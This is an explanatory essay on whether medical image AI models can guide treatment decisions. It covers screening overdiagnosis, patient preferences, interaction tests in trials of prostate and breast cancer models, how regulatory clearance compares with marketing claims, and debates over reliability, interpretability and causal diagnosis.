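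Nobody can identify which women have been overdiagnosed, because once a surgeon removes a tumour, no one can observe what it would have done. The same missing outcome makes treatment effects hard to learn. Researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis for whole groups, for instance by checking whether people invited to screening still have more diagnosed cancers many years later than people who were not invited, and the estimate depends heavily on the method.

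*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, published in July 2026, cites a British review that put overdiagnosis in breast screening at 11% to 19% and the reduction in breast cancer deaths at about 20%. It also quotes a more favourable estimate, in which screening 1,000 women saves the lives of 8 and overdiagnoses 4, while another 47 survive breast cancer and 12 die of it. By that count, about 6% of the 71 diagnoses are overdiagnoses, roughly half the lower British figure. Many women would accept either balance of benefit and harm, but some would not.

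Prostate screening shows the problem more starkly, although it usually starts with a blood test for a protein called PSA rather than an image. In a European trial with more than 180,000 men, screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer by 20% after a median of nine years. To prevent one death, doctors had to screen 1,410 men and treat 48. Some of the other 47 would have developed symptoms later, and some may have died of the cancer despite treatment, so not all of them were overdiagnosed. After 23 years, deaths from prostate cancer were still 13% lower in the screened group, and doctors had to diagnose fewer men for each death prevented than at nine years.

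A more sensitive image model could find more of the dangerous cancers early, but also more of the harmless ones. Even if a model forecast each tumour's growth perfectly, doctors and patients would still have to decide which tumours to treat, because many carry a small but real risk.

### The same scan and different choices

Men with low-risk prostate cancer can often choose between having surgery or radiotherapy now and being monitored, which means regular tests and treatment only if the cancer progresses. Surgery lowers the chance that the cancer will spread, but it can leave a man incontinent or impotent.

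Suppose two men have identical scans, biopsies and prospects, and that surgery would lower each man's risk of the cancer spreading by 5 percentage points but raise his risk of a lasting side effect by 20. The first man thinks the side effect would be a tenth as bad as spread, so to him the added risk is equivalent to a 2-point increase in the risk of spread. That is less than the 5-point reduction, so he should have surgery. The second man thinks the side effect would be half as bad as spread, which makes the added risk equivalent to 10 points, so he should choose monitoring. Both men are right, and more information about the tumour would not bring them to the same decision unless it changed the predicted outcomes.

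In The Star's *AI can't answer this crucial question for patients* (2026), James Weinstein, a surgeon who works for Microsoft, and Ogan Gurel, a physician who studies AI and patients' decisions, say they have studied systems trained to optimise medical outcomes without any information about patients' values. They write that such systems are good at identifying what usually works for similar patients but much worse at recognising what a particular patient wants to protect or avoid. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures from that research. Its main example is a retired teacher with an abnormal heart rhythm, who arrived frightened and convinced that there was only one correct option after an AI symptom checker favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring, which also had good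 evidence behind them, suited those aims better.

In the formula from Djulbegovic and colleagues, w already stands for a patient's preference, and a doctor or a computer program can ask for it. Weinstein and Gurel's conclusion that AI cannot address the question of what matters most to a patient therefore seems too strong. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* presents a method for eliciting a person's threshold and using it to choose between a biopsy, no biopsy and following a statistical model, with prostate biopsy as its example. A program that asked both men about side effects and put their answers into the calculation would correctly recommend surgery to one and monitoring to the other.

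The arithmetic in this reply works, but it is hard to get a reliable number to put into it. A man who has never been incontinent may not know how bad he would find it, and his answer may change after he talks to someone who has lived with it. The teacher arrived wanting to do whatever the symptom checker favoured, and a program that had asked for a preference then would probably have recorded the wrong one. A doctor can make the same mistake by asking too early or not asking at all.

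Preferences are also of little use without good estimates of what each option would do. If the 5 points in the example come from confounded records, a careful interview about side effects will not correct them. A model that takes only a scan and returns "operate" or "monitor" has to weigh benefits against side effects the same way for every man with that scan, including one who would never weigh them that way.

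## Image models tested on chemotherapy, hormone therapy and surgery decisions

Some developers have built image models to guide treatment. Most of these models analyse slides of tumour tissue, and their developers say they identify the patients who benefit from a particular drug. This is a claim about a treatment effect, so accurate forecasts of patients' outcomes are not enough to support it.

### The interaction test

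To show that a score is a predictive marker, researchers need a trial that assigned the treatment at random. They divide the patients by score, estimate the treatment effect in each group and check whether the effects differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this a treatment-by-marker interaction.

Cancer trials usually express a treatment's effect as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of some event, such as the spread of the cancer, among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated patients. A hazard ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.5 means that treatment halves the rate. If a score is purely prognostic, the hazard ratio is about the same for high-risk and low-risk patients. High-risk patients still gain more in absolute terms, but treatment doesn't reduce their rate by a larger proportion.

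To show that a marker is predictive, researchers have to test the difference between the hazard ratios in the two groups it defines. A common mistake is to call a marker predictive because the benefit is significant in one group and not in the other. Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.70 in both groups, but 400 patients in one group have a recurrence and only 100 in the other. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.58 to 0.85 and 0.47 to 1.04. The benefit is significant only in the group with more recurrences, even though the drug works equally well in both.

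### Hormone therapy for prostate cancer

Many men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer also take drugs that suppress testosterone. This hormone therapy makes the cancer less likely to spread, but it can cause hot flushes, sexual problems, muscle loss and weaker bones. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body), so many men take the drugs without benefiting from them.

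Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, describe a model meant to identify the men who need hormone therapy. They trained one network to extract features from 2.5 million small patches of biopsy tissue, without outcome data. They then trained a second network to combine these features with clinical data and estimate how far hormone therapy would lower a man's risk of metastasis. They classed the third of men with the largest estimated reductions as positive.

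The second network was trained on data from 2,024 men in two trials, one in which everyone had hormone therapy and one in which nobody did. Because the therapy was not randomly assigned, the network could have treated other differences between the trials, such as how laboratories stained the slides, as effects of the drugs.

The next test was much stronger. Spratt's team fixed the model's weights and threshold, then applied it to RTOG 9408, a trial it had not learned from. That trial had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. A cue that only distinguished the two earlier trials would have been useless there. The paper calls the two statisticians who ran the analysis independent, but both worked for Artera, the company that sells the model.

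| | Model-positive men | Model-negative men | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 543 | 1,051 | 1,594 |
| Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | 14.4% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Metastasis within 15 years, with hormone therapy | 4.0% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Hazard ratio | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.19 to 0.63 | 0.59 to 1.43 | 0.45 to 0.90 |

The hazard ratios here are of a type that allows for men who die of something else first. The table contains enough information to check the interaction approximately. On a logarithmic scale, the widths of the confidence intervals imply standard errors of 0.306 for the positive group and 0.226 for the negative group. The difference between the groups, in standard errors, is

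(ln 0.92 − ln 0.34) / √(0.306² + 0.226²) ≈ 2.6

Spratt and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01, which means a difference this large would arise by chance in about 1 in 100 trials if the drugs worked equally well in both groups.

Among men who had radiotherapy alone, those the model classed as positive developed metastases at nearly twice the rate of those it classed as negative (hazard ratio 1.93). Among men who also had hormone therapy, the positive group had a somewhat lower rate than the negative group (hazard ratio 0.72, though the confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 1.34). A prognostic score would have put the same group at higher risk whether or not they had hormone therapy.

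Among 1,000 men like those in the trial, about 340 would test positive. Giving all 1,000 hormone therapy would prevent about 39 metastases over 15 years, and giving it only to the men who test positive would prevent about 36. With the second approach, about 660 men would avoid the side effects, but about three more metastases would occur.

Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men with intermediate-risk cancer "did not benefit", but the confidence interval for men with a negative result runs from a 2.8-percentage-point increase in the risk of metastasis to a 3.7-point reduction. If the true effect is at the favourable end, the drugs would prevent 24 metastases among those 660 men. A man with a negative result who fears the cancer much more than four months of side effects could still reasonably take the drugs.

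The trial does not show that the model identifies men who live longer because of hormone therapy. In men the model classed as positive, the therapy cut deaths from prostate cancer within 15 years from 12.7% to 2.6%, compared with a fall from 6.5% to 5.3% in those it classed as negative. But the difference in treatment effect between the two groups was not statistically significant for overall survival (p = 0.23). Spratt's team had expected this, because 78% of the deaths in the trial were from other causes. That explanation is reasonable, but the men's median age was 71 when they joined the trial, and some would want to know about overall survival before agreeing to treatment.

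Spratt's result comes from one old trial, so replication matters. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a later AI marker that predicted benefit from long-term hormone therapy in men with high-risk cancer, using data from several randomised trials. This makes the general approach more credible, but it does not replicate Spratt's result, because the treatment was longer and the men had more dangerous tumours.

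The review also warns that stored slides from old trials may come from an unrepresentative set of patients, and that ordinary hospitals prepare and scan tissue in more varied ways. In RTOG 9408, slides were missing for 380 of 1,974 men, split almost evenly between the two arms (184 and 196), so the gap probably did little to distort the comparison.

### What the regulator authorised

In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software called ArteraAI Prostate for prognosis only. The software estimates a man's ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, to help doctors with "prognostic risk-based decisions". It is not authorised to predict who benefits from hormone therapy. Artera accurately described the decision in its announcement as permission to "prognosticate long-term outcomes".

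However, Artera also sells the ArteraAI Prostate Test. In its brochure, the company lists a prediction of benefit from short-term hormone therapy among the test's results, and notes that an influential set of American treatment guidelines recommends the test for this purpose. A doctor who knows that the FDA authorised "ArteraAI Prostate" could easily assume that the regulator had also reviewed the hormone therapy prediction.

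The prognostic evidence was good on average. In a study of 886 men, 28.1% of the high-risk group and 3.3% of the low-risk group developed metastases within ten years, compared with 8.1% overall. But within the low-risk group, the rate was 9.0% for African American men and 2.9% for other men. The study included only 72 African American men, so this difference is very uncertain, and the FDA tells doctors to keep the small number in mind. If the difference is real, a "low risk" result means roughly average risk for African American men.

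### Estimating a gene test from a slide

About 70% of breast cancers grow in response to hormones and lack a protein called HER2. After surgery for an early cancer of this type, women usually take hormone-blocking drugs, and some also have chemotherapy. To decide who needs it, doctors in richer countries often order Oncotype DX, a test that measures the activity of 21 genes in the tumour. A score of 26 or more counts as high. The test costs about $3,500.

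In *Deep learning on histopathological images to predict breast cancer recurrence risk* (*The Lancet Oncology*, 2026), Shamai, Cohen and colleagues aimed to estimate this score from slides that pathologists already prepare. Their system works in five steps.

1. Software finds the tissue on a scanned slide and cuts it into tiles, each about an eighth of a millimetre across.
2. GigaPath, a foundation model (a large network that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many tasks), converts each tile into a list of numbers. Its makers had trained it on 171,189 slides without labels.
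3. A second network combines the tiles into one score for the slide. It has to learn which tiles matter, because the gene score describes the tumour sample as a whole and nobody has labelled the individual tiles.
4. The system adds information on whether the tumour has receptors for oestrogen and progesterone. Age, tumour size and the pathologist's grade made no significant further difference.
5. It averages the results of five versions of the model, which gives an estimated Oncotype DX score.

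The slides came from TAILORx, a large trial of chemotherapy in women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Shamai's team trained the model on 5,877 of the women and tested it on another 2,407. In the test group, its AUC for identifying a high genomic score was 0.898, compared with 0.780 for a model that used only clinical features. The correlation between the estimated and real scores was 0.73, so the estimate accounts for about half of the variation in the real score.

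The researchers used two thresholds for the model's score and called scores below 16 low risk. Of the 1,097 women who scored below 16, 20 (1.8%) had a high genomic score. Those 20 were about one in 19 of all the women with a high genomic score. Another 289 women scored 26 or more, and 82 of them (28%) did not have a high genomic score. The remaining 1,021 women scored between the thresholds. The model in effect leaves them unclassified, and Shamai and colleagues advise using the gene test or the usual clinical criteria for them.

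Performance remained fairly good at four other hospitals in Israel and Chicago, where the AUC ranged from 0.858 to 0.903. The team first multiplied each hospital's scores by a single number so that their average matched the expected average genomic score. Ordinary clinical features were enough to estimate the expected average, so a hospital without access to the gene test could make the same correction.

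Some disagreements between the two scores may not be errors by the model. A pathologist who reviewed these cases found that many of the tumours varied greatly from one part to another. Different slides from the same tumour produced very different estimates, and the genomic score often matched the estimate from one of them. The gene test uses a single tissue sample, which may not represent the rest of such a tumour.

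### Where the chemotherapy result comes from

These results show that the model can approximate the gene test. Shamai and colleagues also write in their summary that chemotherapy's benefit was evident in premenopausal women whom the AI classified as high risk (hazard ratio 0.63) and absent in postmenopausal women whom it classified as low risk (0.94). Most readers would take this to mean that the researchers used the AI to select the women and then compared those who had chemotherapy with those who did not.

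They could not do that for most of the high-risk group, because TAILORx randomized treatment only for women with genomic scores from 11 to 25. The table shows how the trial assigned treatment to women like the 289 in the model's high-risk group.

| Genomic score | Women in the model's high-risk group | Treatment in TAILORx |
|---|---|---|
| 26 or more | 207 | Chemotherapy for everyone |
| 16 to 25 | 78 | Random assignment |
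| Below 16 | 4 | Random assignment from 11 to 15, no chemotherapy below 11 |

So the researchers estimated the hazard ratios less directly. For the first, they began with all the premenopausal women in TAILORx whose genomic scores were between 16 and 25, regardless of how the model had classified their slides. In this group, chemotherapy had a hazard ratio of 0.59 for recurrence, a new cancer or death. They then added a small random sample of women with lower genomic scores, to represent the few such women in the model's high-risk group, which raised the ratio to 0.63.

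For the second calculation, they began with all the postmenopausal women with scores from 11 to 25, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.96. They added a few women with high genomic scores, corrected for the benefit those women would be expected to get from chemotherapy, and got 0.94. In both calculations, the model supplied only the proportion of women to add.

This procedure shows only that the model makes too few errors to change the known results for the genomic groups very much, which is a narrower finding than the summary suggests. It also assumes that the average effect in a genomic group applies to the women the model would pick from it. But the 78 high-risk women with scores of 16 to 25 were not a random sample of their genomic group. If chemotherapy helps half of such women a lot and the other half not at all, the group's average could be the same whether the model picked mostly from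 one half or the other.

The comparison of 0.63 with 0.94 does not test the model either, because one figure is for premenopausal women and the other for postmenopausal women. The two ratios differ by more than chance would easily explain (p is about 0.03 by the method used above for the prostate trial). But TAILORx had already found a benefit in premenopausal women with recurrence scores of 16 to 25 and none in postmenopausal women with recurrence scores up to 25. Showing that the model predicts benefit would require comparing high and low model scores among women of the same menopausal status.

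The evidence is better for the paper's recommendation that postmenopausal women with a low model score can generally avoid chemotherapy. TAILORx found no average benefit from chemotherapy in postmenopausal women with intermediate genomic scores, and 98.2% of the women in the model's low-risk group had genomic scores below 26. The model mostly keeps women with high genomic scores out of the low-risk group, which is enough to make it useful here even if it can't detect differences in benefit.

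For premenopausal women with a high model score, the argument is that most have a high genomic score and that an older trial, NSABP B-20, found a large benefit from chemotherapy in such women. This is plausible too, but the evidence is about the gene test and applies to the model only because the model imitates that test. Shamai and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, calling the estimate of benefit "indirect yet clinically meaningful" and listing the limited randomisation first among the study's weaknesses.

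Technion's announcement of the study is much less careful. In it, the biologist Dvir Aran, one of the study's leaders, calls the model the first "shown to predict treatment benefit in breast cancer" directly from pathology samples. Shamai adds that the trial data allowed the team to test whether the model "truly predicts benefit from chemotherapy, not just recurrence risk". The announcement says TAILORx randomly assigned more than 10,000 patients to chemotherapy or no chemotherapy, but the trial randomised 6,907 of its 10,273 patients. According to the announcement, the researchers also plan to found a company to develop such tests.

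A shorter notice, Technion's *AI Predicts Who Truly Benefits Chemotherapy* (2026), says the system was trained on more than 170,000 samples. That is roughly the number of unlabelled slides used to train GigaPath, but the part of the system that estimates the genomic score was trained on data from 5,877 women. A comment in ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI-driven multimodal strategy improves risk stratification in early breast cancer* more accurately describes the work as a prognostic score that can be used to infer the result of an expensive gene test.

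Researchers could run a direct test using data from the women TAILORx randomised. ECOG-ACRIN (2026), the research group that ran the trial, lists a later conference presentation by Shamai on predicting chemotherapy benefit in premenopausal women with intermediate genomic scores. A direct test would be most informative in this group.

The model could be most valuable in countries where few women can get the gene test. According to Shamai and colleagues, about 5% of eligible patients in India get the test, and in low- and middle-income countries 80% to 85% of patients with this type of cancer still receive chemotherapy. Scanning a slide costs less than a dollar. Doctors there would use the model in place of clinical criteria, and it estimates the genomic score much better than clinical features do. In the test group, standard criteria put 482 postmenopausal women at high risk, and the model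 classified 151 of them as low risk. The main reservation is that the data include few patients from such countries, where tumours and slide preparation may differ.

### A randomised test with a mixed result

Artera also has a breast cancer model, and Geyer, Filipits and colleagues have run the kind of test on it that Shamai's model still needs. They used slides from the NSABP B-20 trial, which randomly assigned women with hormone-sensitive cancer to the drug tamoxifen alone or with chemotherapy. Unlike TAILORx, B-20 randomised treatment across the whole range of risk. The researchers grouped the women by the model's output and presented the results in December 2025.

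The model was strongly prognostic. Women in its high-risk group developed distant metastases at about four times the rate of those in its low-risk group. But across all the patients, the effect of chemotherapy did not vary significantly with the model's score.

Among women aged 50 and over, however, the interaction was significant (p = 0.01). In the high- and intermediate-risk groups combined, 10% of those who had the fuller of the trial's two chemotherapy regimens developed distant metastases within ten years, compared with 21% of those who took tamoxifen alone. In the low-risk group, the figures were 7% with chemotherapy and 5% without it. Among younger women, chemotherapy helped in both risk groups.

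One plausible reason for the difference is that chemotherapy can stop the ovaries from working, which lowers a younger woman's hormone levels and may slow the cancer whatever the tumour looks like under a microscope. But researchers who divide a trial by age get extra chances of finding a significant result, and Geyer and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Artera (2025) used the result for women aged 50 and over to summarise the study in its conference announcement.

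Another trial, SWOG S8814, can help settle whether the age result is real. It tested chemotherapy in postmenopausal women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The radiation oncologist Corey Speers presented an analysis of Artera's model in this trial in 2026, and VJOncology's *ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that the model identified the patients most likely to benefit from chemotherapy. Whether this confirms the B-20 finding depends on the interaction test, because a score that only predicts prognosis would also identify the women with the most to gain in absolute terms.

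The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast on 4 May 2026, according to its database entry (FDA (2026)). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* again limits the approved use to prognosis. The software estimates a woman's risk of distant metastasis within five and ten years of surgery, using her slides, her age, tumour size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. In The Pathologist's *ASCO 2026 FDA Cleared AI Put to the Test* (2026), Speers introduces his study as an evaluation of an FDA-cleared model "for prognosis and chemotherapy benefit prediction", although the clearance doesn't cover predicting chemotherapy benefit.

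### Ataraxis and the problem of doctors' choices

Ataraxis AI, a company in New York, sells a test called Breast CTX that is designed to estimate the effect of chemotherapy. It predicts a woman's outcome with and without the treatment and reports the difference. The company says its software adjusts for how doctors choose whom to treat. It offers CTX as a laboratory-developed test, which laboratories can generally sell in the United States without an FDA review.

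*Estimating individual benefit from adjuvant chemotherapy in hormone receptor–positive breast cancer*, a 2026 ASCO conference abstract by the company's researchers and their academic partners, describes the method. Doctors and patients chose the treatment, rather than having it assigned at random, both in the 12 groups of patients used to develop the model and in the 435 University of Chicago patients used to test it. Of those 435, 113 had chemotherapy.

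In the third of patients with the largest predicted benefit, 98.0% of those who had chemotherapy were free of recurrence after five years, compared with 74.4% of those who did not. Among patients with a low predicted benefit, the figures were 97.0% with chemotherapy and 97.5% without it. The interaction between predicted benefit and chemotherapy was significant (p = 0.005) after adjustment for age and cancer stage.

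This result probably overstates the benefit of chemotherapy. It implies that chemotherapy cut recurrences from 25.6% to 2.0%, a reduction of 92%, whereas in the randomised NSABP B-20 trial it reduced metastases by about half in the women who seemed to benefit most. The Ataraxis groups are small, so chance may explain part of the difference. Confounding probably contributes too, because patients who go without chemotherapy despite a dangerous tumour are often frail or unwilling to have treatment, and some may also stop taking their hormone-blocking drugs.

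Adjusting for confounding requires similar patients in each treatment group. In the Shamai team's University of Chicago data, nearly all the patients whom their model classified as high risk had received chemotherapy. The team had too few untreated patients to compare them with and decided that they could not imitate a randomised trial. Ataraxis compared a larger group, the top third by predicted benefit, which would include more untreated patients. The comparison may still depend heavily on a small number of them.

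In the launch statement, Ataraxis AI says that researchers have also validated CTX in randomised trials, but it does not name the trials. The company has also announced plans to test its breast cancer tools on data from large French-led trials. Applying the locked CTX model to data from a trial such as B-20 and publishing the interaction test would be far more convincing than results from another set of hospital records.

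### Trials of acting on a test

An interaction test on stored slides does not measure what happens when doctors use the result. Doctors may ignore it, or patients may refuse to go without chemotherapy.

OPTIMA, a randomised trial, compared treatment guided by Prosigna, a 50-gene test, with chemotherapy for everyone in patients whose cancers were high-risk by standard criteria. CancerNetwork's *Prosigna-Guided Adjuvant Therapy Shows Noninferiority in ER+/HER2– Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that the guided group did not do meaningfully worse, and that about two-thirds of patients may have no real chance of benefiting from chemotherapy.

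The result shows that such trials are feasible and that a test can spare many people chemotherapy without a clear loss. It doesn't automatically apply to an image model that estimates a different gene test. Shamai and colleagues write that their model still needs prospective studies, and Technion says the team is preparing clinical trials in Brazil and India.

### Leaving out an operation

Some patients have drugs or radiotherapy before surgery to shrink the tumour, and sometimes it disappears. Doctors treating breast cancer usually confirm this by operating. If a pathologist finds no cancer left in the removed tissue, the patient has had a pathologic complete response, and the operation removed only healthy tissue. A model that could recognise these patients beforehand might spare them surgery.

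Ataraxis sells a related test, Breast NEO, which estimates the probability of a complete response from a biopsy taken at diagnosis, before any drug treatment. Park, Howard and Wysocki (2026) present this kind of prediction as a way to plan treatment and reduce overtreatment. It could help a doctor choose between drugs or decide whether to give drugs before surgery.

A forecast made at diagnosis is weak evidence for skipping surgery months later. Even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, a patient with an 80% chance of a complete response has a 20% chance of cancer remaining in the breast. By the time surgeons decide, new scans and biopsies can show how the tumour responded, so a model for this decision should use images taken after drug treatment.

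The most important error such a model can make is to miss residual cancer. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients still have cancer after drug treatment, and that a model detects it in 54 of them and correctly clears 30 of the 40 patients whose cancer has gone. Its sensitivity is 90%, but 6 of the 36 patients it clears, or 17%, still have cancer.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the same balance of harms as other treatment thresholds. If an unnecessary operation does 5 points of harm and removing leftover cancer brings 95 points of benefit, surgeons should operate whenever the probability of leftover cancer is above 5%. To get below 5% in the example, the model could miss at most one of the 60 cancers, a sensitivity of about 98%.

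The threshold is higher when doctors can safely operate later. Some people with rectal cancer already avoid surgery if examinations and scans show no tumour after radiotherapy and drugs. They return for frequent checks so that doctors can catch any regrowth. If close monitoring lowered the benefit of operating immediately from 95 points to 45, the threshold would rise to 10%.

Researchers can measure how often a model misses residual cancer by running it on stored scans from patients who later had surgery and checking its results against the pathology reports, which reliably record whether cancer remained. They can't use those scans to learn how often a missed cancer would have grown back, or whether a later operation would still have cured it, because surgeons removed the tissue in every case. Answering those questions would require a trial in which some of the patients the model classifies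 as cancer-free skip surgery and are followed for years.

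## Whether a medical decision requires understanding

People who object to letting an image model choose a treatment often say it does not understand the patient. "Understanding" covers at least four abilities, and a doctor or a model can have some without the others.

| Ability | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performing in new settings | Try the model at hospitals that supplied no training data, and vary suspected shortcuts | Surgical ink cut a skin cancer model's specificity from about 84% to 46% |
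| Predicting the result of an intervention | Compare the predicted treatment effects with those in a randomised trial | Artera's prostate model passed this test in one trial |
| Recognising exceptions | Include cases unlike the training data and see whether the model abstains | An ordinary chest X-ray classifier will give even a skull X-ray a score |
| Giving reasons that match the computation | Change the feature named in the explanation and see whether the score changes | The curves in Caruana's pneumonia model are the whole of its calculation |

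A model can explain its predictions accurately and still be a poor guide to treatment. The reasons Caruana's pneumonia model gives match its computation exactly, but a hospital that followed what it learned about asthma would send home patients who need intensive care. Conversely, doctors could predict that aspirin would relieve pain about seventy years before anyone worked out how.

The practical dispute is about which of the four abilities a system needs before doctors act on its output, because the abilities are what affect the patient's treatment. Some philosophers would say that a machine with all four still understood nothing, and they may be right.

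### Whether reliability is enough

Doctors cannot fully explain why lithium steadies mood, but few people think they should stop prescribing it. Defenders of opaque models argue from such cases that a medical tool has to work, and that careful testing can show whether it does. They add that plausible theories have often misled doctors. Surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial the people who took them developed lung cancer and died at higher rates.

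Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this view a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that a process does so includes checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on arbitrary modelling choices, the system's track record and the judgement of experts. If an opaque program for calculating chemotherapy doses does well on all of these, the doctor is justified in believing that its dose is right.

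Durán and Jongsma hold that a program's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its output, but not in acting on it. Their example is a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors who agree completely about the risk, and who both want to be safe, may still act differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

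Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become unreliable. In their example, a program correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign that a doubtful scan shows serious cancer. If the factory later closes, the program may overestimate the danger to people who live nearby, and some of them may have unnecessary surgery. As with overdiagnosis in screening, these patients are hard to identify, and Véliz and colleagues say only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

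In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answer that their list of evidence is open to additions, such as measures of a system's uncertainty. They also answer that doctors have a duty to judge whether an output is reasonable and to prevent harm. This reply is only partly convincing, since a doctor can't see overtreatment in an individual patient either. A better answer is that a randomised trial is itself evidence of reliability. The factory example shows what kind of testing the reliability view requires, and that someone has to repeat some of it when circumstances change.

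Regulators now usually expect a new drug to have trials showing what happens to patients who take it, while most of the evidence on image models concerns accuracy. Anyone who wants to treat a model like a drug should therefore ask for trials of treatment decisions made with it, which few models have had.

### Whether people must be able to inspect the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for consequential decisions. People can follow these models directly, as with a short list of rules or a points score. She contrasts them with a black box paired with an explanation, a second method that approximates or illustrates the black box's behavior. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, the black box would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10%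 of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

An explanation can also be accurate but uninformative. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two heat maps, one marking the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute. The maps look almost the same, and they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share this distrust of added explanations, particularly as a guide to decisions about individual patients. If a map highlights a shadow on a man's lung, the model may have responded to a tumour or to an old scar that resembles one, and the map looks the same either way. Even if such maps are usually sensible, the doctor needs to know whether this one is. The tests by Chapagai and colleagues support the argument,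 because maps looked as plausible for false alarms as for correct calls. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes the researcher Boris Babic and his colleagues, who call what users gain from added explanations "ersatz understanding".

Rudin concludes that developers should build models that need no added explanation. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that developers should validate models rigorously, on their own data and on data from elsewhere, and warn against requiring explainability. Durán and Jongsma also reject added explanations as a basis for trust, because the method that produces them is opaque too and would need its own explanation. This argument does not apply to Rudin's interpretable models, which are their own explanations.

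Rudin argues that interpretable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. She is responding to the concern that, under her proposal, an interpretable model might miss cancers that an opaque one would find. Her main example comes from criminal justice, where a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as well as a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

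She also gives a general reason to expect this. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely it is that people can read at least one of them. D'Amour's team described much the same fact as a danger, because a developer can't tell from an ordinary test which of the equally accurate models relies on a shortcut. A developer choosing among such models therefore has good reason to pick one in which a shortcut would be visible.

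Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's answer is a prototype network. During training, it selects parts of images as typical examples of each class, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it measures how similar parts of the image are to these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. A user can see every comparison that contributed to the result. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from.

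A prototype that consisted mainly of a chest drain would reveal that the model was using the drain as a shortcut. But a neural network still calculates how similar an image is to each prototype, and people can't interpret that calculation. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that noise or image compression too faint for people to notice could change which prototypes an image matched. Differences between scanners might do the same. So the case for inspection is strong for models that use tables of clinical data and much weaker for those that use scans.

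Being able to read a model does not make its patterns causal, either, as the asthma curve shows.

### Whether diagnosis and treatment need causal models

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. The first level concerns association, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. The second concerns intervention, such as what will happen if the patient takes aspirin. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether the aspirin stopped the headache, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Pearl argues that questions at the second and third levels can't be answered from data about associations alone.

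*Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019) defines diagnosis as finding the diseases most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms. For example, angina may be causing an elderly smoker's chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is correlated with these symptoms because it is common among smokers, but it probably is not causing them.

Their method asks how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a doctor could remove the disease and change nothing else. They call the answer expected disablement:

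expected disablement = sum over possible outcomes of (symptoms that disappear) × P(outcome | evidence, do(disease = absent))

The term "do" marks an intervention. It means that someone removes the disease, as opposed to observing a patient who never had it. Suppose the smoker has a 30% probability of emphysema and a 20% probability of angina. If he has emphysema, curing it would remove an average of 0.1 symptoms, and if he has angina, curing it would remove 2. The expected disablement is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for emphysema and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for angina. A program that ranks diseases by probability puts emphysema first, and one that ranks them by expected disablement puts angina first. (These numbers are invented.)

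Richens and colleagues, two of whom worked only for the company Babylon Health, tested both kinds of ranking on 1,671 written cases. They also gave 44 doctors at least 50 cases each. The doctors listed as many possible diseases as they liked, 2.58 on average, and the programs had to give lists of the same length. A list counted as correct if it included the true disease.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
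| Doctors | 71.4% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.5% |
| Counterfactual ranking | 77.3% |

Both programs used the same model of diseases and symptoms, so the improvement came entirely from using it differently to rank the diseases. The counterfactual program ranked the true disease higher in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%, and it helped most with rare diseases. The accuracy of the top suggestion rose by only 2.5%. Most of the gain was further down the list, which matters when a doctor is deciding what else to test for.

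This is good evidence that causal questions can improve diagnosis, but not that diagnosis requires them, because ranking diseases by probability already matched the average doctor. The study also provides little evidence about diagnosis from images. Doctors and epidemiologists supplied the program's causal structure and probabilities, and the cases were written descriptions with the symptoms already identified. A network trained on labelled mammograms has no comparable causal structure to query.

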